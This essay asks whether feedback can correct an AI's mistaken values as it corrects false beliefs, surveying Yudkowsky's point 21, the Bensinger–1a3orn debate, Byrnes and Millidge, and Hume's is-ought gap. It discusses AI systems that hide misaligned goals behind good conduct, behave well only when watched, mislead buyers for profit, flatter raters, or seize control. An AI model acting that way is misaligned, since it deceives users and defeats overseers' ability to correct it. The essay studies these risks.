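# Can Real-World Feedback Correct Mistaken Values as It Corrects Mistaken Beliefs?

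## Beliefs, values and the kinds of feedback that could correct them

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence pursue the aims that people want it to pursue. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from an enormous body of human writing, which contains false statements as well as prejudice, cruelty and greed. When a model acts, for example by writing software or running a shop, it exposes some of the false statements, because plans based on them fail. Alignment researchers disagree about whether failure can also expose and correct bad values. Philosophy has an older version of this disagreement. People have also had to correct their own mistaken beliefs and values, in science and in politics, so the relevant evidence extends well beyond computing.

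### Two kinds of error

A belief error is a false belief about how the world is or what an action will cause. A doctor makes a belief error if she prescribes an antibiotic for influenza because she thinks it kills the virus. A value error is caring about the wrong thing, or caring too much or too little about something. A second doctor makes a value error if she knows the drug will do nothing but prescribes it because the manufacturer pays her a commission. She gives her income too much weight relative to her patient's interests. Both doctors write the same prescription, so a pharmacist who saw only the prescription could not tell which error led to it.

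Values are of two kinds, final and instrumental. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, describe final value as the value a thing has as an end, "for its own sake", and distinguish it from intrinsic value, which depends on the thing's internal properties. If we apply this idea to what people want rather than to what is valuable, a final value is something a person wants for its own sake. An instrumental value is something she wants because she believes it will bring about something else she wants.

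The distinction between instrumental and final values matters because an instrumental value depends on a belief and is usually abandoned when that belief is. If a card player carries a coin only because he thinks it wins him games, evidence that it does not removes his reason for carrying it. A final value does not depend on a belief of this kind. Whether evidence can correct it in some other way depends in part on the is-ought gap, the thesis that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is alone.

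Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that "value" means a numerical estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning but a moral or ethical principle in discussions of alignment, and papers do not always make clear which meaning is intended. An estimate of future reward is a forecast, and therefore a belief. A program that lowers this estimate after receiving less reward than predicted has corrected a mistaken belief, even though researchers call the estimate a value.

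### Mistaken by what standard?

A belief is correct if it matches the facts. It is much less clear what makes a value correct, and people who argue about "bad values" in AI often have different standards in mind.

The most practical standard for judging a system's values is what its designers intended. By this standard, a system has a mistaken value if it cares about something its designers did not mean it to care about, or neglects something they meant it to respect. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard when it warns that an assistant pieced together from the many voices in its training text "may value things we never intended". The standard is fairly easy to apply because designers can write down their intentions and compare the system's conduct with them. But it takes the designers' own values for granted, so software that a fraudster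 built to cheat pensioners would have no mistaken values if it cheated them as intended.

Under another standard, a value is mistaken if its holder would not endorse it on reflection, with more information and more time to notice inconsistencies. For example, someone who resents a colleague may realize that the resentment is only envy, and disown it. A learner could in principle find such errors through its own thinking. But a value that survives reflection is not mistaken by this standard, and cruel values might survive if they are thoroughly consistent.

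If moral truths exist, a value can also be mistaken because it conflicts with them, regardless of what its designers intended or what its holder would say after long thought. Philosophers disagree about whether such truths exist, and those who accept them disagree about how anyone detects them.

These standards can conflict. If an office program refuses to help its owner spy on the staff, it has a mistaken value by the standard of the owner's intention, but quite possibly not by either of the other two. A claim that experience has "corrected" a value therefore means little without a stated standard.

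### What a language model takes from text, and what later training adds

Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict a very large body of text. The model assigns a probability p(x) to each piece of text x, and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the average of −log p(x) over the whole collection. The average is low when the model gives high probability to what people wrote, regardless of whether it was true or decent.

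Language models acquire false beliefs during pretraining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that large text collections contain many factual errors, which a model fresh from pretraining may reproduce. They also show mathematically that such a model would make some errors even if its training text contained none. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call errors copied from people "imitative falsehoods". A model that imitates human text more closely can repeat more human superstitions. When the researchers asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a smaller version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answered that the mirror would shatter, while the largest version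 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

Models also acquire values through pretraining, though less directly than beliefs. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave a pretrained Claude model the opening of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. In the model's continuation, David chose his own ambitions and wrote a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues argue that to predict such a passage, a model has to represent what the characters believe and want. On their account, pretraining gives the model a repertoire of characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users then talk to. They are unsure how complete this account is.

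A model can represent a selfish character without being selfish, just as a novelist can. But it matters how much of the model's repertoire of characters carries over to the Assistant, and some of it does. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that further training on stories about human characters can pass the characters' traits to the Assistant, even though the stories contain nothing about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the pretraining text itself. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems cut their models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and later training weakened the effect but did not remove it.

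The later stages, together called post-training, are much shorter than pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step of training an openly published model. The 32-billion-parameter version spent about 47 days in pretraining and related stages, on trillions of words and word fragments, and about nine days in post-training. In those nine days it learned from demonstrations, comparisons and rewards, which *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats as three separate kinds of training.

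In supervised fine-tuning, the model still predicts text, but the text now consists of demonstrations, which are example answers for it to imitate. It learns to respond to a question instead of continuing the page, and it also picks up much of the outlook that the examples express, according to *Value Drifts* (2025). Preference optimization works on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely than the rejected one. Lambert observes that both answers in a pair may be wrong, and the label records only which was better.

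In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score, called the reward, can come from almost anywhere, so we cannot infer what the feedback measured just from knowing that a model was trained this way. If the task is to add up the primes below 20, a short program can return 1 if the answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. For an explanation of an economic concept, developers may use a second model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. A shop could base the reward on its sales ledger.

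### Three signals

Feedback is any signal that depends on the results of a prediction or action and changes the learner. The simplest kind is prediction error, the difference between what the learner predicted and what it observed. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) imagine a health assistant that predicts how a user's heart rate or sleep will change if it recommends a gym, then uses the actual readings to revise its model of the world. The readings can show that the prediction was off by an hour of sleep, but not whether the assistant ought to care about the user's sleep. Pretraining also uses prediction error, but the model is predicting text, so its prediction that "seven years of bad luck" will follow a broken mirror may be accurate even though the superstition is false.

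A different kind of feedback scores an action by its measured results. Silver and Sutton call such a reward grounded because it comes from events in the world rather than from a person's judgement of the action. Their examples include exam results, profit, sales and energy consumption. Somebody still has to choose which quantity to reward, and a reward based on sales will favour any action that increases sales.

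The remaining signal is people's approval. For example, an expert rates a health assistant's advice as good or bad, usually before anyone has followed it, which is why Silver and Sutton call this "prejudgement". They object that an agent trained this way cannot discover strategies that its raters underrate. This is a real drawback for correcting beliefs, because the rater's false beliefs affect the score. Unlike a sales figure alone, though, the score also reflects the rater's values, so a rater who objects to a profitable lie can mark it down.

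Human opinions can fall on either side of the distinction between approval and measured results. Silver and Sutton count a user's report that a cake tasted good or that a headache has eased as grounded, because it describes a consequence, but they don't count an expert's verdict on the recipe. They also list "likes" as grounded signals, which seems strained, since a like may reflect an effect on the reader or simply approval of the post.

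### A sales agent that learns from profit

In an invented example, an online shop uses an AI agent to decide when to advertise and what to tell visitors. The agent wrongly believes that demand peaks on Mondays. Its only final value is profit, and it does not care whether it misleads buyers. The owner wanted profit from customers who know what they are buying, so this indifference is a value error by the standard of the designer's intention.

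The agent gives up its belief about Mondays. It forecasts a rush that does not come, and after a few weeks of sales figures it moves its advertising to the days when people do buy.

Meanwhile it tries two pitches. Out of every 100 visitors, an honest pitch sells 30 items and a misleading one sells 33. Each sale brings 10 in profit, so the honest pitch earns 300 and the misleading one earns 330. The same shop records that corrected the belief now reward the bad value. They would do this for any learner trained on profit alone. If the learner began with some concern for buyers, the feedback would push a sound value towards a worse one.

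Now suppose that 5 of the 33 misled buyers return the item, and that each return costs the shop only the profit on that sale. The misleading pitch then earns 28 × 10 = 280, less than the honest pitch's 300, so the agent switches to the honest one. With three returns, the two would have tied. Whether honesty is more profitable thus depends on how soon buyers notice the deception and how easy the shop makes returns, neither of which affects whether misleading them was wrong. The agent has learned something true about returns, but it still cares only about profit.

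Approval might have worked better or worse, depending on what the reviewer knew. A reviewer who knew the product could have marked the misleading pitch down on the first day, before any returns, but one who did not know the claims were false might well have preferred it, as three extra buyers in every hundred did.

"The agent became honest" could describe three outcomes. In the first, only its behaviour has changed. It uses the honest pitch because that pitch scored higher, and it may try deception again with the next product. In the second, it has acquired an instrumental value. It wants buyers to understand what they are getting because it believes that confusion leads to returns, so it might rewrite an unclear product page that nobody had complained about. It wants this only as long as it holds that belief. If the shop stops accepting returns, deception earns 330 again and the agent no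 longer has a reason to be honest. A final value has changed only in the third outcome, where the agent wants buyers not to be misled as an end in itself and accepts 300 when it could have had 330.

The example stipulates that the agent cares only about profit, which excludes the third outcome. Nobody can stipulate this about a real model. Training changes a model's parameters regardless of why it behaved as it did, and rewarding honest conduct for long enough could conceivably produce an attachment to honesty itself, much as people grow fond of work they first took for the money. The owner could not detect this from the shop's accounts, because while returns stay costly, all three versions of the agent give the honest pitch and earn 300 per 100 visitors. She would learn which version she has only where honesty costs money, for instance in a clearance sale with no returns.

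## The argument that reality punishes false beliefs but not wrong values

The sales figures in the invented shop corrected the agent's belief about Mondays but not its indifference to buyers. Some alignment researchers expect real-world feedback to correct the beliefs of nearly every capable AI in the same way, while leaving its wrong values in place. The best-known statement of this argument is point 21 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks advanced AI is likely to kill everyone.

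### Point 21

Yudkowsky starts with questions of fact, such as what the environment is really like, how to investigate it, and what a given action would do to it. He says each has a single answer, or "a single bucket of answers". Two learners may begin with different ideas about the tides, but if both watch the sea for long enough, they should arrive at much the same tide table.

Prediction errors help correct false beliefs. When a learner has a false belief, its predictions fail, or as Yudkowsky puts it, "reality hits back". When an AI model's predictions fail during training, its loss, the number that measures its errors, goes up. Gradient descent, the usual training method, then adjusts the model to reduce the loss. It can correct faulty ways of reasoning as well as single beliefs, because a model that misreads evidence will keep making bad predictions. The corrections also tend to fit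 with whatever else the model has got right, since truths about the world do not contradict one another.

Wants differ from beliefs in that there is no limit to the utility functions an agent could have. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. An agent could want diamonds, digits of pi, or contented customers, and it could use the same tide table in every case. Many of these utility functions are also stable. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, illustrates this with a pill that would replace an agent's preferences with someone else's. The agent will normally refuse it, because the new preferences are worse by its present ones. Bensinger allows for exceptions, such as an agent that wants its preferences to match the other's. Yudkowsky calls these stable utility functions "reflectively coherent", meaning that the agent can examine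 its goals for as long as it likes and find nothing it wants to change. Such goals therefore contain no value error by the standard of the agent's own reflection. Yudkowsky judges them by what the designers intended, and he asks for very little of that, mainly that the AI leave people alive.

Suppose the designers wanted an agent with utility function U, but training produced one with utility function V. If U and V lead to the same action in every training situation, the agent's loss is the same as it would have been with U, so gradient descent has no difference in loss to correct. In other situations, U and V may lead to very different actions.

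Beliefs seem to have the same problem during training, since two theories that fit all the data have equal loss. But when an agent later acts on a false belief in a new situation, its plan fails, and it has a reason to look for the mistake because it wants its plans to succeed. If it acts on a wrong value, the plan may succeed and get the agent what it wanted, which gives it no such reason. Yudkowsky's point 21 depends on this difference, though he leaves it largely implicit. The point does not depend on the is-ought gap, because it is about what training does to a learner, not whether values follow logically from facts.

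Yudkowsky's evidence is human history. Natural selection favoured people with high inclusive fitness, meaning those who left many copies of their genes, including copies carried by relatives. Yet it produced people who want food, sex and company, and hardly any who want to maximize copies of their genes. For most of prehistory, this difference had little visible effect. Once people could reason well enough to reach the Moon, they could also make contraceptives, and they used them. Yudkowsky concludes that capabilities "generalize further than alignment", where "generalize" means to keep working in situations unlike those in training.

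### Bensinger and 1a3orn

GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, followed instructions and kept within moral limits fairly well. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett considered whether this should make the people at MIRI more hopeful. He added that they had never denied that an AI could understand human values. In the comments, Bensinger explained why he still expected it to be much easier to make an AI understand human values than to make it care about them. He wrote that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against wrong preferences.

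One of his reasons is that flaws in reasoning affect many subjects. A defect that keeps an AI from learning biochemistry will probably damage its grasp of economics too, so training it on almost any subject helps to remove the defect. But caring less about people does not make anyone worse at astronomy, so trainers have to aim at values directly.

A pseudonymous commenter, 1a3orn, replied that this asymmetry was "only contingently true". Trainers write the loss function, so they choose what it penalizes. If half of the training examples reward a model for doing the right thing, bad conduct raises its loss just as false facts do. Bensinger and 1a3orn disagree less than they appear to, since Bensinger says trainers must aim at values directly and 1a3orn says they can. The remaining question is how much effort this takes and how well it can be done. Anyone can get accurate data about tides by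 observing the sea, but somebody has to judge what counts as the right thing. Yudkowsky argues elsewhere in *AGI Ruin* that human raters make regular, predictable errors, and a model that learns their ratings perfectly will learn the errors too.

Later evidence suggests that values may spread from one area to others more than Bensinger allowed. *Selective Generalization* cites emergent misalignment, the finding that further training on only insecure computer code led models to give "wildly misaligned" answers. If bad conduct can spread this way, good conduct might too, and trainers would not have to teach each value separately. They would still have to teach some good conduct directly, because learning facts about a subject like astronomy would not correct a model's values.

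Bensinger's more difficult case is an agent that does what its designers want while pursuing a different goal. They want it to maximize the amount of diamond in the universe. It wants to calculate digits of pi, but it believes that making diamonds is the best way to do that, perhaps because it has worked out that its designers want diamonds. It makes as many as an agent that values diamonds for their own sake. 1a3orn's point about choosing the loss function doesn't solve this problem, because any loss function that measures only conduct gives both agents the same score, no matter who wrote it. The three honest sales agents, all earning 300, posed the same difficulty.

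1a3orn's better answer is that a model gets its goals from the behaviour that trainers reinforce. If nothing in training rewarded an interest in pi, it is hard to see where the interest would come from. I don't think this is decisive, since people acquired a love of music without any obvious reward for it, but it does limit what Bensinger's example can prove. The example shows that an agent can score perfectly and still have the wrong goal. How often training produces such an agent depends on which of the many equally successful minds it tends to find, and neither commenter had evidence about that.

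Bensinger also argues that having some of the right values does not lead an AI to acquire the rest. An AI that has come to like carbon atoms is, in a sense, halfway to liking diamonds, but nothing pushes it the rest of the way. Capabilities are different, because an agent that has half the skills it needs will want the others to achieve its own goals.

1a3orn answered that "sure there is" such a push, because feedback becomes more detailed as learning proceeds. A model that has learned not to lie, but not that one may lie to Nazis, is next marked down for refusing to lie to them. A simulated robot likewise learns to stumble forward before it learns to walk. This fairly describes training while someone is giving feedback. But a half-skilled agent keeps improving its skills after the feedback stops, while a half-kind agent has no comparable reason to become kinder. More detailed feedback would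 also fail to expose the pi-lover, unless the trainers thought of a situation in which making diamonds and calculating pi required different actions.

Bensinger's claim may have an important exception. Someone who cares about a friend and has bought her the wrong present will try to find out what she likes. An AI with only some of the right values could acquire the rest in much the same way if it wanted to learn what people want and to accept correction from them, but its trainers would have to instil that wish first.

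A third commenter proposed that other agents do punish wrong preferences, since they may destroy or modify an AI whose goals offend them. This partly answers Bensinger's astronomy example, because an astronomer whom nobody can stand may lose her telescope time. But other agents can punish only conduct that they notice, and only while they are strong enough. They would not catch the pi-lover, and their threats would give it another reason to keep making diamonds. They also don't reliably push a half-decent agent towards decency, since in a gang of fraudsters the honest member is the one in danger. The commenter conceded that pressure from other agents would not produce everything people count as morality.

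### The comparison with evolution

Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, argues from human evolution, as Yudkowsky does. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) expects an AI's abilities to leap at some point to subjects far from its training, and its good behaviour to prove shallow at the same time. He calls this the sharp left turn. In his evolutionary example, our ancestors ate because they were hungry, not because they had calculated the effect on their genes. When their descendants became able to do that calculation, they did not start eating for that reason, and they invented condoms.

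Quintin Pope is one of the best-known critics of the analogy between evolution and AI training. According to a reader's summary of his *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), natural selection acted on the genome, which shapes a brain only indirectly, whereas AI researchers train the whole system directly. To train people as directly, evolution would have had to adjust the connections in a man's brain each time he preferred an evening with friends to having another child. Pope thinks AI training is more like what a person learns during life. In his view, people like ice cream because eating it rewarded them, which is what their training would suggest, so AI developers should avoid rewarding what they do not want.

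A second difficulty is that natural selection has no intentions, so a childless couple is not departing from anything a designer meant. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, and compares the genome to the program a researcher writes and a human life to a training run. He then avoids both difficulties by imagining a demigod, Ev, who designs human beings 100,000 years ago and intends them to have high inclusive fitness.

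Ev gives people a powerful ability to learn and innate drives such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sweet food. She tests them in Africa, adjusts the design until they behave as she hoped, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, people still like sugar and sex. But they have filled their world with ice cream, video games and birth control pills, and some take Ozempic because they dislike the appetite she gave them. Almost none of them want high fitness for its own sake. If they did, Byrnes points out, men would offer their life savings to be sperm donors.

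In this story, the drives stayed the same while people changed their surroundings by inventing things that Ev had never tested them with. This argument is better than the one about natural selection because it still holds against Pope's objection. AI researchers may train a system directly and still be unable to test it with inventions it has yet to make.

Ev, the fictional designer in Byrnes's story, might not be disappointed in humanity. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace have argued, in Byrnes's summary, that humanity has not done badly by evolution's measure, since it has not died out, most people still want children, and its descendants may settle other planets. Byrnes replies that readers can give Ev whatever original aim they like, because she is fictional, and that what matters is her surprise. I think this concedes too much, because the pessimistic argument needs Ev to regret the result,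 and a designer can be surprised by a result and still be content with it. The story also keeps Ev away for 100,000 years, whereas an AI company can check its models every day and retrain them if it dislikes what it sees.

### How closely people supervise the learner

Beren Millidge argued the opposite of Yudkowsky's conclusion in a 2024 essay, *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities*. As Byrnes puts the argument, which Pope shares, people generally find it much easier to say what they want than to work out how to achieve it. Byrnes does not know how to create a super-plague, for example, but he knows he is against it. On this view, an AI that learns people's preferences can apply them to plans that no one, including the AI, can yet carry out, and it can ask when it is unsure.

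Millidge and Yudkowsky are partly talking about different things. Millidge's argument is good evidence that an AI will be able to tell whether people would want the super-plague. But that judgment is a belief about what people want, and the pi-lover could hold it too. Yudkowsky doubts that the AI's own goals will agree with it. Millidge's optimism depends on the AI being firmly motivated by what people want, which leaves open whether that motivation would last as the AI learned more.

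Byrnes thinks the answer depends on how much the AI learns by itself. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, because they produce ideas, throw out the bad ones and build on the rest. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess in a similar way by playing against itself, with the rules of the game determining who had won. A learner that can do this in every subject will keep discovering options that its trainers never considered. It can test whether a plan works as many times as it needs to, but it will have no comparable way to test whether the plan is good.

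Millidge's argument holds if people take part in each round of discovery, because they can judge each new option as it turns up. An AI that goes through thousands of rounds alone is closer to Ev's humans. Byrnes expects developers to build this kind of AI eventually, because an AI that has to wait for human judgement cannot run a company or replace a research team. He is mostly pessimistic for that reason. In early 2025, he judged that publicly available models did not yet learn in this way to any significant degree.

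At the end of that year, a researcher writing as evhub (2025) took a similar view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a public version of a document for staff at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The researcher considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones. People could still understand what a model was doing by reviewing it directly, evhub wrote, even where the records were long enough that a second model's help was useful. Good behaviour while people can still review models this way supports Millidge, but it counts for little against Yudkowsky, who never predicted bad behaviour under these conditions.

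Close supervision is itself limited by the quality of the supervisors' values. Byrnes mentions research on dangerous viruses, which governments permit and often fund, though he thinks its risks far outweigh its benefits. An AI that shared its supervisors' preferences would help with the research. It would have no value error by the standard of its designers' intention, but the supervisors might still come to regret the work if they thought about it for longer.

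### Errors that an agent can notice in itself

The pessimistic case no longer needed evolution as its main support by 2026. A restatement from that year begins with trainers' mistakes. Bugs, bad labels and unforeseen strategies make every training environment somewhat different from what its designers believe it to be. These mistakes do relatively little harm to capabilities. If engineers mean to teach a model weather records and accidentally load Spanish Wikipedia, it still ends up knowing more than before. But if they mean to teach it sincerity and their raters prefer agreeable answers, it learns to be agreeable instead.

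A well-meaning model may do worse in training than an unscrupulous one. It might lower its reward by spending time wondering whether yet another calculus problem is the best use of its efforts, or by declining to tell a rater what he wants to hear. So the problem can begin in the training situations themselves, before the model faces new ones, much as the misleading sales pitch beat the honest one while the shop's records were working properly. Point 21 allowed for training that fails to distinguish good values from bad, and this version adds training that rewards bad values more than good ones.

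It also spells out the part of the argument that Yudkowsky left implicit. Suppose a model has learned the false rule that answers to problems with logarithms nearly always start with the digit 2. Later it uses a logarithm in a program that simulates a suspension bridge in a storm. When the simulation goes wrong, the model looks for the cause, finds the false rule and drops it without a trainer's help. Now suppose the model was meant to learn niceness, but instead learned to value seeming nice while making people psychologically dependent on it. It may notice this about itself, but the wrong value causes no failure like the one in the simulation, and the model will use the values it already has to decide whether to change.

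The comparison is good, though its second half is less bleak than it looks. A model that also valued people's independence could well disown its wish to make them dependent, as the envious colleague disowned his resentment. But it could equally disown its niceness. Reflection makes an agent's values more consistent with each other, but whether they become better by anyone else's standard depends on which were strongest at the start.

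### Correcting values on purpose

Together, these arguments make a strong case that no process corrects an AI's values automatically in the way that failed predictions correct its beliefs. The usual replies do not overturn this case, because the feedback 1a3orn describes comes from trainers, and the pressure from other agents depends on who those agents are. But point 21 does not establish that trainers who set out to correct a model's values must fail.

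Yudkowsky does not claim that point 21 alone shows alignment will fail. In *AGI Ruin* he says that nothing he describes is impossible in principle, and that people would work out which methods succeed if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. His pessimism about alignment in practice comes from other items on the list. He argues that people must get a dangerously capable AI right on the first attempt, because a bad enough failure would kill everyone. He also argues that they cannot train against lethal behaviour by letting it happen and penalizing it, and that a clever enough AI can behave well because it knows someone is watching. Anyone who rejects these premises can accept point 21 in full and still expect alignment to go well.

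Developers can at least measure how far deliberate correction currently generalizes. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI calls generalization the "fundamental challenge" of alignment (quoted in Reece 2026, *Alignment and distrust*), and the results so far are mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports some of the least encouraging. Training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI changed its behaviour in situations close to those the documents described. On more realistic tests, in which the model chatted or carried out tasks, it made no substantial difference which kind of document the model had read. Tice, Radmard and colleagues had found a more durable effect from a similar idea, so the result may depend on the model and the method. *Selective Generalization* reports a consistent trade-off in which training for new capabilities weakened alignment,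 and simply mixing in alignment data was not enough to prevent this.

Anthropic set AI agents to devise remedies for ten kinds of misbehaviour. The agents' best method against deception still worked outside the situations it was trained on, in a test with many turns of questioning, and on a model 4.5 times larger. It did not reduce the model's capabilities, and it outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. In other work, Anthropic found that models generalized better from alignment training if they were first taught the content of the document that describes their intended conduct. Judged by what the designers intended, these are real corrections, and they extend beyond the examples in the training data. However, the tests measure only conduct, and people can still examine a model 4.5 times larger.

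Trainers can also widen the range of situations used in training. The shop owner could have included a clearance sale with no returns to penalize agents that were honest only for profit. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes something similar for much larger decisions, such as whether to evade human control or how to run the world if given the chance. It also warns that this could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent reasoner. An AI that recognizes that an opportunity to seize power is staged learns how to behave in staged situations, and may behave differently in real ones.

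An AI's values may not need to be right everywhere. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025), a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that an AI with thoroughly alien motivations could still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. The pi-lover would then be harmless if it made diamonds in every situation it ever met. Yudkowsky would answer that the most important situation is one where the AI could really take control, and trainers cannot rehearse that situation with the real stakes.

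## Whether evidence can change what a rational agent wants

Point 21 is about training, which changes a learner whether or not it reasons well. Philosophers ask a related question, whether any amount of evidence could require an agent that reasons perfectly to want something new. Most of their answers go back to one paragraph in the third book of David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740).

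### Hume's paragraph and its challengers

In the paragraph that one modern edition titles *An Observation which may be found of some importance*, Hume complains that the moral writers he has read start with statements about God or human affairs, all using "is" and "is not". Then, without any announcement, every sentence contains an "ought". Hume wants them to explain how an "ought" can follow from statements of such a different kind. For example, nobody can deduce "the factory ought to shut this drain" from "this drain kills fish" without adding a premise such as "killing fish is wrong".

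In the paragraph, Hume only asks how an "ought" can follow from an "is" and doubts that anyone can explain it. Later philosophers turned this doubt into the claim that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone, known as Hume's Law or the is-ought gap. Hume also argued, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, that moral distinctions do not come from reason alone, because they can influence what people do and reason alone cannot. Reason alone could be unable to motivate people even if Hume's Law were false, since someone might deduce from the facts that he ought to visit his aunt and still have no wish to go.

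Arthur Prior, a logician from New Zealand, attacked Hume's Law in 1960 using only elementary logic. Pigden (2025), in a review titled *Barriers to Entailment*, presents the attack as a dilemma about the sentence "Either the English commonly drink tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot." This sentence follows from the fact that the English commonly drink tea, because "p" always entails "p or q". If the sentence is moral, then a moral conclusion follows from a fact. If it is not moral, then we can combine it with the factual (though false) premise that the English do not commonly drink tea, and the two together entail that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is a moral conclusion. In both cases, a moral conclusion follows from premises that are not moral.

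It is hard to say what is wrong with Prior's inferences. The best current answer is in Gillian Russell's *Barriers to entailment* (2023), which uses the standard logic of obligation, where something ought to happen if it happens in every ideal world. The set of ideal worlds can change while all the facts stay the same. In Pigden's summary, premises are descriptive if changing the set never changes whether they are true, and Russell's theorem is that descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion unless they make it true whichever worlds are ideal. Prior's first inference falls under this exception. Given that the English drink tea, "the English drink tea or New Zealanders ought to be shot" is true whichever worlds are ideal. The second inference takes that "or" sentence as a premise, along with the premise that the English don't drink tea. Both can be true only if New Zealanders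 get shot in every ideal world, so together the premises are already normative.

The exception also covers an objection to an earlier theorem by Restall and Russell. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, noted that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory", since whatever is true in all worlds is true in the ideal ones. Such an obligation holds whichever worlds count as ideal.

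In John Searle's 1964 counterexample, Jones tells Smith that he hereby promises to pay him five dollars. Jones has therefore made a promise. To promise is to put oneself under an obligation, so Jones is under an obligation and, other things being equal, ought to pay. Every step seems to report either what Jones said or what "promise" means. R. M. Hare and others replied that the argument needs someone to accept the practice of promising. An anthropologist, for example, can report that a duelling code obliges an insulted man to fight without thinking that he ought to. Searle's side can answer that anyone who uses the word "promise" in earnest has already accepted the practice. The dispute has not been fully settled, though Russell's book offers new replies to counterexamples that rely on speech acts. But even if Searle is right, he has only derived a true sentence about what Jones ought to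 do, and Jones may accept the whole proof and still want to keep the money.

Hume's Law also implies less than people often think. Pigden concludes that it doesn't support the view that value claims are neither true nor false. Russell proves it together with other results that hardly anyone disputes, such as that statements about the past don't entail statements about the future. People still learn about tomorrow's tides from yesterday's, because they assume that the sea will keep behaving as it has. Facts might likewise be evidence about values without entailing them, if some assumption connected the two.

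### One test result, two opposite decisions

In decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, an agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be and a utility to each complete outcome. The agent evaluates an act by its expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. When the agent gets new evidence, it revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule. The new probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its old probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

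Suppose a river warden has to decide whether a factory may keep a drain open. She wants the fish to live and would prefer not to cost the factory money. A rival fishery owner in her place would want the fish dead and, failing that, would enjoy seeing the factory pay for a closure. Both think there is a 20% chance that the waste is poisonous. They order a test that is positive for 80% of poisonous waste and 10% of harmless waste, and the result is positive. Since 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, each of them raises the probability of poison to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.08), or two-thirds.

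| | Warden | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Utility: drain open, fish live | 10 | 0 |
| Utility: drain open, fish die | 0 | 10 |
| Utility: drain shut, fish live | 6 | 4 |
| Expected utility of leaving it open, before the test | 8 | 2 |
| Expected utility of leaving it open, after the test | 3.3 | 6.7 |

Before the test, the warden would have left the drain open and the rival would have shut it. After the test, they agree completely about the waste, but she shuts the drain and he leaves it open. More tests would bring their beliefs even closer to the truth but would not change the utilities in the table, because Bayes' rule has no term for utility. If the residents who appointed the rival wanted a living river, he has a value error by the standard of their intention, and further testing of the water will not correct it.

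The value that changed was instrumental. "The drain stays open" can come true in several ways, some with dead fish and some without, so how much someone wants it to be true depends on which way they think is likely. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, point out that a fully specified possible world can come true in only one way, and on the standard picture an agent's desire for such a world does not depend on the agent's beliefs.

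Standard decision theory has no rule by which evidence requires an agent to change her utility function. This reflects how the theory is built and is not a discovery about people. Someone may read about fish farming and lose her taste for salmon, and a decision theorist can record the change by giving her a new utility function.

### Lewis's test of desire as belief

The obvious way to let evidence change an agent's desires is to make them depend on its beliefs about what is good. The philosopher David Lewis examined this idea in *Desire as belief* (1988) and *Desire as belief II* (1996). He was defending Hume's view that desires move people to act, while beliefs only guide their actions. In Lewis's version of this view, actions "serve our values according to our credences", or degrees of belief.

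Lewis begins with a case against his own view, in which a belief seems to override your desires. A philosophy department must hire either Neiss, who is your friend and a pleasure to work with, or Meane, who is neither but is slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good. Lewis replies that wanting the best candidate is also a desire, though a cold one.

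Lewis's opponent could accept that and say that a rational agent's cold desires match its beliefs about the good. Let A be "the town builds a bypass" and A° be "it would be good if the town built a bypass". The opponent then holds that V(A) = P(A°), where V(A) is how much the agent wants A, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P(A°) is how strongly it believes A°. If this were always true of rational agents, any evidence about whether the bypass would be good would change how much they wanted it.

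Lewis takes his account of V from Richard Jeffrey's decision theory. V(A) is the average value of all the worlds in which A is true, each weighted by its probability given A. If the agent learns A, V(A) stays the same because the weights were already conditional on A. This fits common sense, since finding out that the bypass will be built does not make it a better or worse idea. Critics call this assumption Invariance.

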